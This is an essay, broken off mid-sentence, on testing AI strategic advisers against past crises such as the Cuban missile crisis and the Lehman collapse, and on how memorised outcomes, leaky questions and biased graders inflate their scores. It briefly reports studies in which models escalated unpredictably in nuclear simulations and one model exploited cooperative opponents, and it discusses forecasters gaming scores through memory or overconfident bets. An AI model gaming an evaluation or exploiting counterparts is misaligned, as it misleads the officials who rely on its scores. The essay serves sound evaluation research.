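# Testing AI strategic advisers on past crises, and the problem that they already know what happened

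## What a historical test of an AI adviser is, and why anyone would want one

In a historical test of an AI adviser, testers give an AI system the information a government had on a past date, ask it for a forecast, an assessment or a recommendation, and score the answer against what people know now. This is usually called a backtest, a term from finance, where traders run a new strategy over old prices before they risk money on it. The past date is called the as-of date, and the system should receive no information from after it. An adviser here is any AI system that a state asks for help with a strategic decision, such as whether to blockade an island or rescue a bank. Most candidates today are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

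Governments are already trying such systems. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, report that many of the first uses in foreign ministries and militaries look administrative, but that interest is growing in analysis, planning and decision support. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says models might summarise documents and predict an adversary's moves for political leaders. It adds that this is contested, because reading an adversary's intentions takes human insight and empathy.

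### The leader's problem

Staff can catch the mistakes of an adviser that is weaker than they are, but when the adviser is stronger, their disagreement with it no longer shows who is wrong. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, asked in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours how people who might benefit from AI advice can know that they can trust it when the stakes are high. His example is an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets back a rule that suits OpenAI very well. The rule may be good, but the official cannot tell from the advice alone.

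Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *AI for AI for Epistemics* in April 2026. The piece predicted that getting people to trust the right tools of this sort will become harder than building useful ones. It also warned that people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others have adopted, so a mediocre system that gets in early may be hard to replace. That is a reason to check such tools before people come to rely on them.

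Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman considers several kinds of evidence a novice might use, including the experts' interests and how many other experts agree with them, and concludes that past track records may be the best. He argues that novices can later check some claims that they can't judge at first. Ordinary people in the year 2000 cannot say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing in Santa Fe on that day can. If an astronomer keeps predicting such events correctly, the novice can infer that she has some method, even without understanding it, because luck is a poor explanation when a question has innumerable possible answers.

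A leader could use an AI adviser's record in the same way. The cleanest method would be a live test, in which the adviser answers questions while nobody knows the outcome. But confrontations between nuclear powers and worldwide banking panics are rare, and a government that wants to pick an adviser this year cannot wait for ten more of them. It can use past ones instead. Shulman proposes something close to a backtest, which is to find out which rules of reasoning lead AI systems to correct answers on checkable questions, then extend those rules to questions nobody can check. One of his trial questions is whether a system with all the data of 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics.

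Goldman's astronomer, however, made her prediction before the eclipse. Her record was evidence of skill because she could not have looked up the answer. A language model that answers a question about October 1962 in 2026 does so sixty-four years after the event, so its record is not evidence of skill in the same way.

### Two decisions

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered a secret group of advisers, the executive committee of the National Security Council. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) recounts that Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike but came to favour a naval blockade. A strike would kill Russians and leave no room for diplomacy, and on 21 October the head of Tactical Air Command, General Walter Sweeney, told him that even a large one would destroy only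 90 to 95 percent of the missiles. A blockade would destroy none, and nobody on the committee could make the case that it alone would force the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to remove them, but it kept the strike and an invasion in reserve. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. On 27 October, the day a Soviet battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba, he offered to pledge not to invade the island and, secretly, through his brother Robert, to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the next day.

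American officials decided over a weekend what to do about Lehman Brothers, one of the country's largest investment banks. By Friday 12 September 2008 its lenders were pulling out. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, could put public money behind a sale, as the Fed had done in March for another investment bank, Bear Stearns. They could also press other banks to take on Lehman's worst assets so that a buyer would take the rest, have the Fed lend to Lehman directly, or let it fail. Bank of America, a potential buyer, bought Merrill Lynch instead, British regulators would not approve a purchase by Barclays in time, and the American officials committed no public money. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September with more than $600 billion in assets. Within two days a large money market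 fund that held Lehman debt had fallen below a dollar a share, and the Fed had agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue programme on 3 October. Paulson and Bernanke later said that they had lacked the legal power to save Lehman, which critics dispute.

### Why the model has already read the ending

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer first trains it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text from websites, books and articles. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. Later stages turn this text predictor into an assistant, using selected examples, people's ratings of answers and tasks that a computer can mark. The developer then fixes the weights and releases the model. The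 training cutoff is the date when, according to the developer, the training text ends. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 has nothing in its weights about an event in March 2026, but it may still get that information if a user pastes in a news story or lets it search the web.

A training cutoff limits how recent a model's training text can be, but every widely used model has a cutoff years or decades too late to exclude accounts of a crisis from 1962 or 2008. Morgan's survey of the literature on the Cuban missile crisis includes a 781-page biography of Kennedy by his speechwriter, more than 1,100 pages by the historian Arthur Schlesinger, Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, memoirs from both sides, transcripts of the executive committee's meetings released in stages until 2004, and a feature film. Counting encyclopedia entries, lecture notes and student essays, there are thousands of accounts,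 and nearly all of them include the ending. A model trained to continue such text will tend to continue a story about missiles in Cuba with their withdrawal.

Shulman describes these as questions where the answers "have been spoiled in the training set", so a system can cheat by repeating a memorised answer. This is called training leakage. The inflated score it produces is an example of look-ahead bias, which occurs whenever information from after the as-of date inflates the results of a backtest.

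### What the inflation looks like in a score

Testers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability an adviser states and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, with 22 October 1962 as the as-of date, testers might ask an adviser whether the Soviet Union will agree by the end of the month to remove its missiles from Cuba. The Soviet Union did agree, so an answer of 70 percent scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09, and an answer of 30 percent scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. An adviser that answers 50 percent to every question gets 0.25 each time. Testers average the scores over many questions because a single score is very weak evidence of how well an adviser forecasts.

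The measure has a useful property. Suppose that the evidence supports a probability *p* and the adviser states *q*. Its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero when the adviser states exactly the probability the evidence supports, so overstating or understating it worsens the score. The second term is the uncertainty in the situation itself, which the adviser cannot change. If the evidence available on 22 October really supported 70 percent, a flawless forecaster would average 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 over many questions like that one. A model that draws on its memory of the outcome can assign 99 percent and score 0.0001, so ranking by score would place it above the flawless forecaster.

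### Three ways in for hindsight

Contamination is the presence in a test of knowledge from after the as-of date. This knowledge can come from the model's weights, but also from the case file, the set of documents and facts that the adviser receives. Somebody in 2026 who writes up the situation of 22 October will be tempted to include the facts that turned out to matter and leave out the false leads that filled the real briefings. If the file uses the crisis's customary name, the thirteen days, a reader can even work out when it will end by counting from 16 October. Letting the adviser search for old documents can also contaminate the test. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which calls such testing "past-casting", notes that it is surprisingly hard to make sure that an old news article has no later edits that reveal what happened next.

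The third way knowledge of the outcome can enter the test is through the grader, who may be a historian, a former official or another AI system. A grader who knows that the blockade ended without a war may give good marks to any adviser who recommended a blockade, even for bad reasons. Advice to let Lehman fail, by contrast, looks foolish because of the panic that followed. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what could be known when it was made. The accepted account of the outcome can also change. Morgan writes that the early insider accounts described the missile crisis as an American victory through brilliant management, while recent historians tend to see a near-catastrophe that ended, by luck, in a draw. Graders in 1968 and 2023 could therefore have judged the same advice against different accounts of how the crisis ended.

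Closing one of these routes leaves the others open. A model trained on no text written after 1962 could still learn the outcome from a carelessly prepared case file, or get a higher score than it deserved from a grader who knows that the blockade held.

### How little testing there has been

Pozniak and Sania tried to count the public research that evaluates AI on statecraft. They ran a keyword screen over 79,954 records, mostly titles with abstracts, dated from 2018 to 22 April 2026 and drawn from AI conferences, the AI governance literature and related work. They then had a language model sort 1,370 of these under a fixed coding scheme. It classified 413 as broadly relevant, most of them about cyber and information operations. AManual check found that 12 of these dealt with statecraft proper, about 0.015 percent of the original records.

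Seven of the 12 concern games, six of them the board game *Diplomacy*. The other five deal with real statecraft, though none of their titles describes a backtest. They cover escalation by language models, wargame play compared with human experts', bias over territorial disputes, the balance between interests and ethics, and the safety of military decision-support systems.

The count of a dozen is more informative than the percentage, because most papers at AI conferences have nothing to do with foreign policy. The count seems fairly reliable for what it covers. The screen caught all 17 papers that Pozniak and Sania had planted as a check, and a sample of 500 rejected records contained no missed evaluation of statecraft. But they read only titles and abstracts, and they acknowledge that governments and vendors may run classified tests that outsiders can't see.

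Outside those 12, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) put six models through four geopolitical simulations built for training students, and notes that systematic comparisons with human decisions remain scarce. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which models escalated unpredictably and changed their decisions when researchers reworded or reran the prompt. In one of them, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. Simulations like these show how a model tends to behave, but they can't show whether it would have read a real adversary correctly, because the adversary is invented or played by another model or a student.

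### What a test could be for

One use is to choose between advisers, which may matter a lot. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games of cooperation and betrayal. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile ones and did much worse as a result. A government that runs several candidates through the same past crises could see such differences before it signs a contract. The ranking may still hold if all the candidates recall the outcomes equally well, but a candidate that has absorbed more history than the others will rank first because of what it remembers, not because it gives better advice. Pozniak and Sania would not want a single ranking anyway, since they argue for narrow, well-defined tasks and for comparing people alone, the model alone and the two together.

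A historical test can also help a leader decide how far to rely on an adviser already chosen. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that whether models are reliable and properly calibrated matters a great deal for the choices people make with their help. An adviser is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. A leader who knew that an adviser was well calibrated on a rival's reactions but poorly calibrated on the behaviour of bank creditors would know when to ask for a second opinion. Contamination does the most damage to this use of the test, because it requires accurate scores and not just an accurate ranking of advisers.

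A contaminated test can also be useful for finding faults, because remembering the outcome generally raises a model's score. A model that gets the Soviet response wrong after training on thousands of accounts of it, or that switches its recommendation from blockade to air strike when someone rephrases the question, has a weakness that shows up even with the help of memory. A correct answer from the same model is much harder to interpret, because it may have come from memory.

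## Deciding what to ask the adviser

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy needed to know how Khrushchev would respond to a blockade of Cuba, whether nuclear warheads had already reached the island, and whether to blockade it or bomb it. A tester could put any of these questions to an AI adviser, but could fully check only the first two answers against the historical record. Later events show how Khrushchev responded to a blockade, and Soviet sources show where the warheads were, but there is no evidence of what an air strike would have led to.

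### Forecasts

A forecast states how likely an event is by a certain date, and testers can give it a Brier score once they look up whether the event happened. The question should take the government's own action as given. If a tester asks on 16 October whether the superpowers will be at war by the end of November and says nothing about American policy, the adviser has to work out

P(war) = P(blockade) × P(war | blockade) + P(air strike) × P(war | air strike) + …

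with one term for each option. A bad answer could then come from misreading Kennedy or from misreading Khrushchev. A president doesn't need a forecast of his own decision. He needs the probability of war under each option, and history supplies an outcome for only one of them.

Testers also need to be careful when mixing likely and unlikely events, because an average score can hide skill at predicting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate averages 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.0475 on the rare events, where lower is better. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages 0.125 overall. Someone who has no insight into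 the rare events but averages 0.15 on the coin flips gets a better overall score, about 0.1. This is a problem for testing strategic advisers, because the events a leader most needs warning of, such as a nuclear launch, are rare. Testers can report the rare events separately, but they will need many questions to include more than a few events that actually happened.

### Facts hidden at the time

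American intelligence could not establish in October 1962 whether warheads for the missiles had reached Cuba. The first shipment had in fact arrived on 4 October. Testers can ask the adviser for an assessment of a question like this and score its probability as they would a forecast, except that the correct answer comes from an archive or a witness.

*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that historians test one another in "retrodiction" tournaments. Organisers would collect recently released documents, give participants some context, and ask them what the documents show and how confident they are. The method suits AI advisers well, because a model cannot have memorised a file that was still closed at its training cutoff. Britain's National Archives withhold many government files for twenty years, and researchers often know which files exist and when they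 will open, so a tester could collect a model's answers now and check them after the release. This gives only partial protection, because a model that knows how a crisis ended can use the ending to guess what the files say.

Some hidden facts never come to light. Gill and colleagues warn that wars have destroyed records and that some people wrote little down. Motives are especially hard to establish. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, recalls that he and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but still had no hard evidence of why Kennedy and Khrushchev made some of their key decisions. They suspected that Khrushchev himself was never clear about which of his reasons for sending the missiles mattered most.

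The accepted answer can also be wrong for decades. Kennedy believed that Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba because he doubted the president's resolve, and many scholars later repeated this. According to Lebow, evidence from the Gorbachev era suggested that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared an invasion of Cuba. A tester in 1970 would probably have marked this second explanation wrong. It is safer to ask the adviser where the warheads were than why Khrushchev sent them.

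### The unobserved alternative

Leaders most want recommendations from an adviser, and recommendations are the hardest answers to score. In the Cuban missile crisis, advice to bomb the missile sites was better than advice to blockade Cuba if an air strike would have led to a better outcome. We can't observe that outcome because the United States chose the blockade.

Even if the adviser recommends what the government actually did, the tester knows only how that action turned out, not whether a private approach to Khrushchev would have got the missiles out of Cuba with less danger. That one outcome is also weak evidence of how risky the action was. The blockade ended peacefully, but it could still have had a one in five chance of ending in nuclear war, which would make it a much worse idea than its result suggests.

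Medical researchers get around the same problem by assigning treatments to many patients at random and comparing averages. But governments choose between blockades and air strikes according to the opponent and the stakes, so past blockades and air strikes may have had different results because of the situations rather than the policies.

People still disagree about whether the Fed could have rescued Lehman Brothers. Bernanke has said since October 2008 that the Fed could lend to an investment bank only against adequate collateral, that Lehman did not have enough, and that a rescue would have broken the law. The economist Laurence Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, argues that the Fed had the authority to lend and that officials held back for reasons other than a belief that they lacked it.

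Ball starts with an extreme run on the bank. Lehman's assets and liabilities, at reasonable valuations, were each about $570 billion, and $115 billion of the liabilities was unsecured debt not due for at least a year. If all the other creditors had demanded cash at once and Lehman could sell nothing, it would have had to borrow $455 billion (570 − 115), with $570 billion of assets to pledge as collateral. A further fall of only about 20 percent in the value of those assets would have used up the margin. Ball thinks Lehman would actually have needed about $88 billion to keep running for weeks or months, and he counts at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme would have accepted as collateral.

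He also points to what officials said at the time. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had declined to commit public funds, and that investors had had time to take precautions. He did not mention collateral, and he later said he regretted the testimony. When Congress's commission on the crisis asked him how large the shortfall was in dollars, he did not give a figure.

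Others side with Bernanke on at least some points. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* reproduces an exchange on the law, which required a loan to be secured to the "satisfaction" of the Federal Reserve Bank making it. Peter Conti-Brown reads this as granting very broad discretion and calls the legal barrier "pure spin". Philip Wallach thinks the Fed could lend only against collateral it genuinely believed to be sound. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* expresses doubt that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. Bernanke made a similar practical point in 2010, saying that customers would have kept deserting Lehman and that a loan would have failed at the taxpayer's expense, as The Independent's *Bernanke* reported.

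Ball's argument about collateral seems stronger than the officials', because he shows his figures and, by his account, they never showed theirs. But his figures cannot establish what a loan would have achieved. Ball writes that we will never know what would have happened to Lehman in the long term after a rescue, although he thinks survival, a sale or a slow winding-down would all probably have done less damage than the bankruptcy.

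A tester can still use the case by asking about the hidden fact separately from the recommendation. The hidden fact is whether Lehman held $88 billion of acceptable collateral on 12 September 2008, and investigators with subpoena powers left a large record that bears on it. That record can't settle whether the Fed should have lent, which is a recommendation.

### Judging a "what if"

Anyone who marks the advice to rescue Lehman as good is making a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. One such claim is that if the Fed had lent Lehman $88 billion on 15 September, no large money market fund would have fallen below a dollar a share that week. Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for counterfactual claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, and Virmajoki (2020) discusses each of them in *Squeezing Water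 out of Stones*.

1. Clarity. The claim should specify what changes and what follows. This one does, whereas "better handling of Lehman would have made the crisis milder" does not.
2. Logical consistency. The reasons linking the change to its result must be compatible with each other and with the change. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because somebody would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a country able to do that would have invented railways too.
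3. Historical consistency. The claim should alter as few established facts as possible. A loan that officials could have made that weekend alters much less than a Lehman that never bought bad property.
4. Theoretical consistency. The reasons should fit well-established theory, in this case about why lenders run from a bank.
5. Statistical consistency. They should also fit well-established statistical patterns, such as how often emergency loans have stopped runs.
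6. Projectability. The reasons should have other implications that people can check. If Fed loans steady investment banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley should have survived, because they borrowed heavily from the Fed after Lehman fell. They did survive, though they had other government help as well.

Lebow objects that international relations has no generally accepted theories that a claim could be consistent with. Tetlock and Belkin themselves worried that each school of thought could produce the counterfactuals that suit it. Two graders from rival schools could apply all six criteria honestly and still disagree about whether Kennedy should have bombed Cuba.

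Lebow keeps some of the criteria and adds others, including asking what else the change would have altered. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he might well have ordered an air strike on the missiles in Cuba. But he might also have sent American forces to save the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and then there would have been no communist Cuba for Khrushchev to arm. Recommendations usually avoid this problem because the adviser picks from options that were really open. Kennedy leaned towards an air strike at first, so we can imagine him ordering one without changing who won the election.

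Lebow's point about long chains does apply to them. Suppose an air strike would have turned out well only if it destroyed enough missiles, the surviving crews held their fire, Khrushchev left Berlin alone and no American invasion followed. If each step had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four was 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. A grader who finds every step plausible can easily overrate the conclusion.

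Lebow says that his criteria can weed out poor counterfactuals but can't validate the rest. The same limit applies when a tester uses them to judge advice, so the tester has to grade a recommendation on its reasoning rather than its result.

One way to check counterfactual answers doesn't require an answer key. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent ending became impossible. Logically the two answers should match, but the experts saw substantially more room for other outcomes when asked about the violent endings. A tester can put both questions to an AI adviser, and if the answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

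### Questions that give away the answer

The people who write the questions know what happened, and their questions can reveal it. This question leakage could help even a model that had never read about the crisis. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks you whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because if nobody had found any by 2035, the traveller would not yet know the answer and could not grade yours.

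The same thing happens when testers take old questions from forecasting websites and keep only those that already have an answer. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can have an answer in 2024 only if the war has begun. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had been settled early. In a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, at least 10 percent were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had been settled. Paleka and colleagues say these flaws make the results hard to trust, but they do not claim that the forecasting systems exploited them.

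Their remedy is to use a question only if the tester could verify the answer at grading time, whatever it turned out to be. This is easy for forecasts about an old crisis, because a deadline in 1962 has passed whatever happened. Hidden facts are harder. Suppose a tester asks whether any Soviet minister privately opposed sending the missiles. A diary could prove that one did, but proving that none did is very hard, so if the tester is sure of the answer, it is almost certainly yes.

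Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset built this way includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that beforehand, so a forecaster who realises it came from a news report should answer yes.

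To see how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from this dataset and tested it on later ones, without any news articles. It picked the right one of four options up to 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from two forecasting websites, it was right only 55 and 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The check is harder to run on the missile crisis, because a model might do well only because its training data covered the crisis.

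Histories, like newspapers, give more space to events that happened, such as a Soviet battery shooting down a U-2, than to the many things officials feared that never happened. Writing a matching question with the opposite answer for each event helps a little, but Paleka and colleagues found that the questions were still too specific. A tester would do better to start from the questions officials were asking at the time.

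### Six questions for 16 October 1962

In this table, "fair" means only that the wording does not give away the answer. A model may still remember it.

| Kind | Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | If the United States blockades Cuba this month, will Soviet or East German forces close the land routes to West Berlin by 31 December? | Fair | American officials worried about Berlin, and the record would show a yes or a no. The answer is no. |
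| Forecast | If the United States blockades Cuba this month, will a Soviet missile bring down a U-2 there on 27 October? | Gives it away | Nobody would choose that aircraft and that day without knowing what happened. |
| Assessment | Are nuclear warheads for the missiles already in Cuba? | Fair | Kennedy needed to know, and Soviet shipping records could have shown either answer. |
| Assessment | By how many thousand does the American estimate of Soviet troops in Cuba fall short? | Gives it away | The wording reveals that the estimate is too low. |
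| Recommendation | Should the president choose a private approach to Khrushchev, a blockade, an air strike or an invasion? | Fair | All four were real options. No outcome can show which was best. |
| Recommendation | How should the president use a blockade to get the missiles out without a war? | Gives it away | The wording reveals both the choice and its success. |

A tester can fix the troop question by asking how many Soviet troops are in Cuba, and the U-2 question by asking whether either side's forces will kill anyone on the other side by the end of November.

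An adviser might infer Kennedy's choice from the words "if the United States blockades Cuba" in the Berlin question, and recommend a blockade for that reason. To prevent this, the tester can ask for the recommendation in a separate session and ask the Berlin question four times, once for each option. Only the answer about the blockade counts towards the score.

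## Choosing the crises, and how many are needed

The six questions above are all about October 1962, so an adviser could do well on them by understanding, or remembering, one crisis. A tester needs more crises, but the ones that come to mind first make a poor sample.

Diplomats asked to name past crises would probably say July 1914, Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962, and bankers would add 2008. These crises are convenient for testing because they have rich archives, but they also take up the most space in a model's training text, so memory helps most with them. They are famous largely because of how they ended. People remember Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, because a world war began within a year. Each famous crisis has also become associated with a lesson, such as standing firm for Munich and leaving the other side a way out for Cuba. An adviser that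 only repeats these lessons will do well on a test that uses the same crises.

### Cases chosen by their endings

Political scientists call this selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested several well-known arguments built on such cases against wider samples. One was that repressing labour helps growth, which scholars had concluded from studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, five fast-growing economies whose governments tightly controlled workers. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for 7 percent, and the slope was slightly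 negative. She points out that such a simple comparison cannot refute the theory, but the wider sample did not show the pattern that had suggested it.

Another of her examples is closer to a forecast. Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military threats helped cause them. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social conditions that Skocpol thought necessary, and checked whether a revolution followed within twenty years of each country losing a war and being invaded or losing territory. Of eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution, in 1952. An adviser that predicted revolution after every such defeat would do well on cases like Skocpol's, but would have been right in only one of the eight Latin American cases.

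A study's end date can mislead in the same way. Albert Hirschman ended his account of Chilean inflation in 1961, when the annual rate was 10 percent, down from 84 percent in 1955, and suggested that competing groups would learn to stop pushing prices up. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had. A tester who grades advice also has to pick an end date. Advice to sign the Munich agreement looks good in October 1938 and terrible in September 1939. Using the same intervals for every crisis, such as six months and two years after the as-of date, is better than stopping wherever the story seems to end.

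Leaders want help with extreme crises, so it is reasonable to test advisers on them if "extreme" describes how the situation looked on the as-of date. A tester can pick confrontations in which both sides had nuclear weapons, or weekends on which a large bank was about to run out of cash, because officials knew those things at the time. But picking confrontations that came within an hour of war, or bank failures that set off a panic, relies on knowing how the crisis turned out.

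### A list to sample from

A tester can draw crises from a list compiled for another purpose instead of choosing them from memory. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, the current release of a dataset begun in 1975, covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021. It includes 1,131 crisis actors, meaning states whose leaders experienced one of these crises as their own. The crisis actors in the Cuban missile crisis are the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba, so a tester could also have the AI advise the Soviet or Cuban government.

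The list includes a state if its top leaders saw a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and an increased chance of military hostilities. A tester needs criteria like these, which depend on what leaders believed at the time and not on whether war followed. The criteria exclude the collapse of Lehman Brothers, so anyone testing financial advice needs a separate list of banking crises.

The International Crisis Behavior Project publishes a narrative summary of each crisis online. The summaries are useful for finding cases, but they can't serve as case files because they include the outcomes. Many of them are probably also in a model's training data, so even an obscure crisis is likely to appear there, though less often than a famous one.

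### Crises that never broke out

Even 512 crises are a selected group, because every one of them became serious enough for leaders to fear fighting. In *Near crises in world politics*, Iakhnis and James (2019) looked for disputes that stopped just short of that point. They define a near crisis as a situation in which leaders see a threat and a limited time to respond but no heightened chance of hostilities. Pairs of researchers searched the news month by month, then the team discussed the candidates and reviewed the scholarly literature on those it kept. They found 86 near crises between 1918 and 2015 that never became crises. In one, from 1950, Bulgaria ordered the deportation of its Turks within three months and Turkey feared a wave of refugees. Another, between Venezuela and Uruguay in 1976, lasted nine days.

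An adviser's test should include near crises, because a test without them rewards alarmism. An alarmist adviser might answer 90 percent every time we ask, at the start of a dispute, how likely either government is to come to fear military hostilities. If every dispute comes from the crisis list, the correct answer is always yes, and the adviser gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If half the disputes are near crises, it scores 0.81 on those and averages 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent.

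Near misses have the opposite problem. None of them ended in disaster, so an adviser that always says "no disaster" gets a perfect score on a test made up only of near misses. To test whether an adviser can recognise danger, a tester has to sample situations that looked dangerous beforehand and accept whatever mixture of disasters and escapes results.

The list of near crises also has gaps. A newspaper search would miss disputes that went unreported, and successful diplomacy may leave little to report. Testers can partly make up for this by drawing some rivalries and months at random, including months when nothing happened. The quiet months also test whether an adviser gives false warnings of war, which could do harm if leaders acted on them.

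### How many crises

Suppose an adviser answers one yes-or-no question about each of ten crises and gets eight right. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses, 56 contain eight or more heads, so a coin would do at least as well with probability 56/1,024, or about 0.055. The result therefore narrowly misses the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of the true success rate from a small sample, runs from about 49 percent to 94 percent. Eight out of ten is thus compatible both with an adviser that is no better than a coin and with one that is nearly always right. A coin is also a weak baseline, because always answering "no war" will beat it on a sample where most crises ended without one.

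A government choosing an adviser will usually want a finer comparison. If its present staff get 60 percent of such questions right, it might pay for a system that gets 70 percent. The number of questions needed to tell the two rates apart is roughly

*n* = [1.96√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 180.

The 1.96 limits to 5 percent the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The formula treats the staff's 60 percent as known exactly. If the tester has to estimate both rates from separate sets of questions, each set needs about 360.

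Some published comparisons are far smaller than this. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* compares six models with people on four scenarios. It reports that the models chose much as people did in the opening rounds, but less so in later ones. Four scenarios are enough to suggest that models differ from people, but not to measure how often either is right.

### Twenty questions about one crisis

Asking more questions about each crisis could bring the total to 180, but the formula assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about the same crisis aren't. An adviser that correctly judges in October 1962 that Khrushchev wants to avoid war will tend to be right about Berlin, the Soviet ships and the missiles for the same reason.

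Statisticians correct for this with the within-crisis correlation, written ρ, which measures how far success on one question goes with success on others about the same crisis. With *m* crises and *k* questions about each, the number of independent questions that would carry the same information is

*mk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

Ten crises with 20 questions each and a ρ of 0.3 give an effective sample size of 200/6.7, or about 30 independent questions. Here are some other designs at the same correlation.

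| Crises | Questions about each | Total questions | Worth this many independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 182 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

With ten crises, the total can never exceed 10/0.3, or about 33, however many questions the tester writes. The 0.3 is an assumption, and testers would have to estimate the real figure from a trial run. At 0.1, the 200 questions about ten crises would be worth about 69, still well short of 180.

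Crises can also overlap with one another. The International Crisis Behavior Project identifies 39 protracted conflicts, such as the one between India and Pakistan, in which the same rivals face each other repeatedly. Ten crises from one rivalry may therefore amount to fewer than ten separate tests.

### One large bet

Correlated questions also reward overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster working in September 2024 on questions about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who assumes a winner may fail badly, but has a much better chance of the top score than one who honestly allows for both results.

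They illustrate this with coins. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether every later toss will land heads two times in three or one time in three. Before the later tosses, an honest forecaster says 50 percent for each and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 67 percent every time expects 0.22 if the hidden toss went the right way and 0.33 if it didn't. The gambler's average, about 0.28, is worse than the honest score, yet over a long run of tosses the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. (Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, which ranks the forecasters in the same order.)

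In a test built around October 1962, Khrushchev's decision corresponds to the hidden toss. If twenty candidate advisers take part and a few happen to assume that he will back down, one of those few will probably come first. The government would then buy the boldest of the lucky guessers, and in its next crisis the opponent might not back down. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble in this way, partly because the models' forecasts are not very consistent with one another. But a fixed tendency to expect opponents to back down has the same effect, even if the model isn't gambling on purpose.

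Their remedy is to test over several separate periods, each with its own as-of date. Changing only the deadline would not help, because questions asked on 22 October about November, December and the following spring all depend on what Khrushchev does that week.

### The best of twenty versions

Developers rarely test a system once. They try different instructions, different models and different ways of laying out the case file, then present the version that did best. If 20 versions have no skill at all and each answers ten questions independently, the chance that at least one gets eight or more right is

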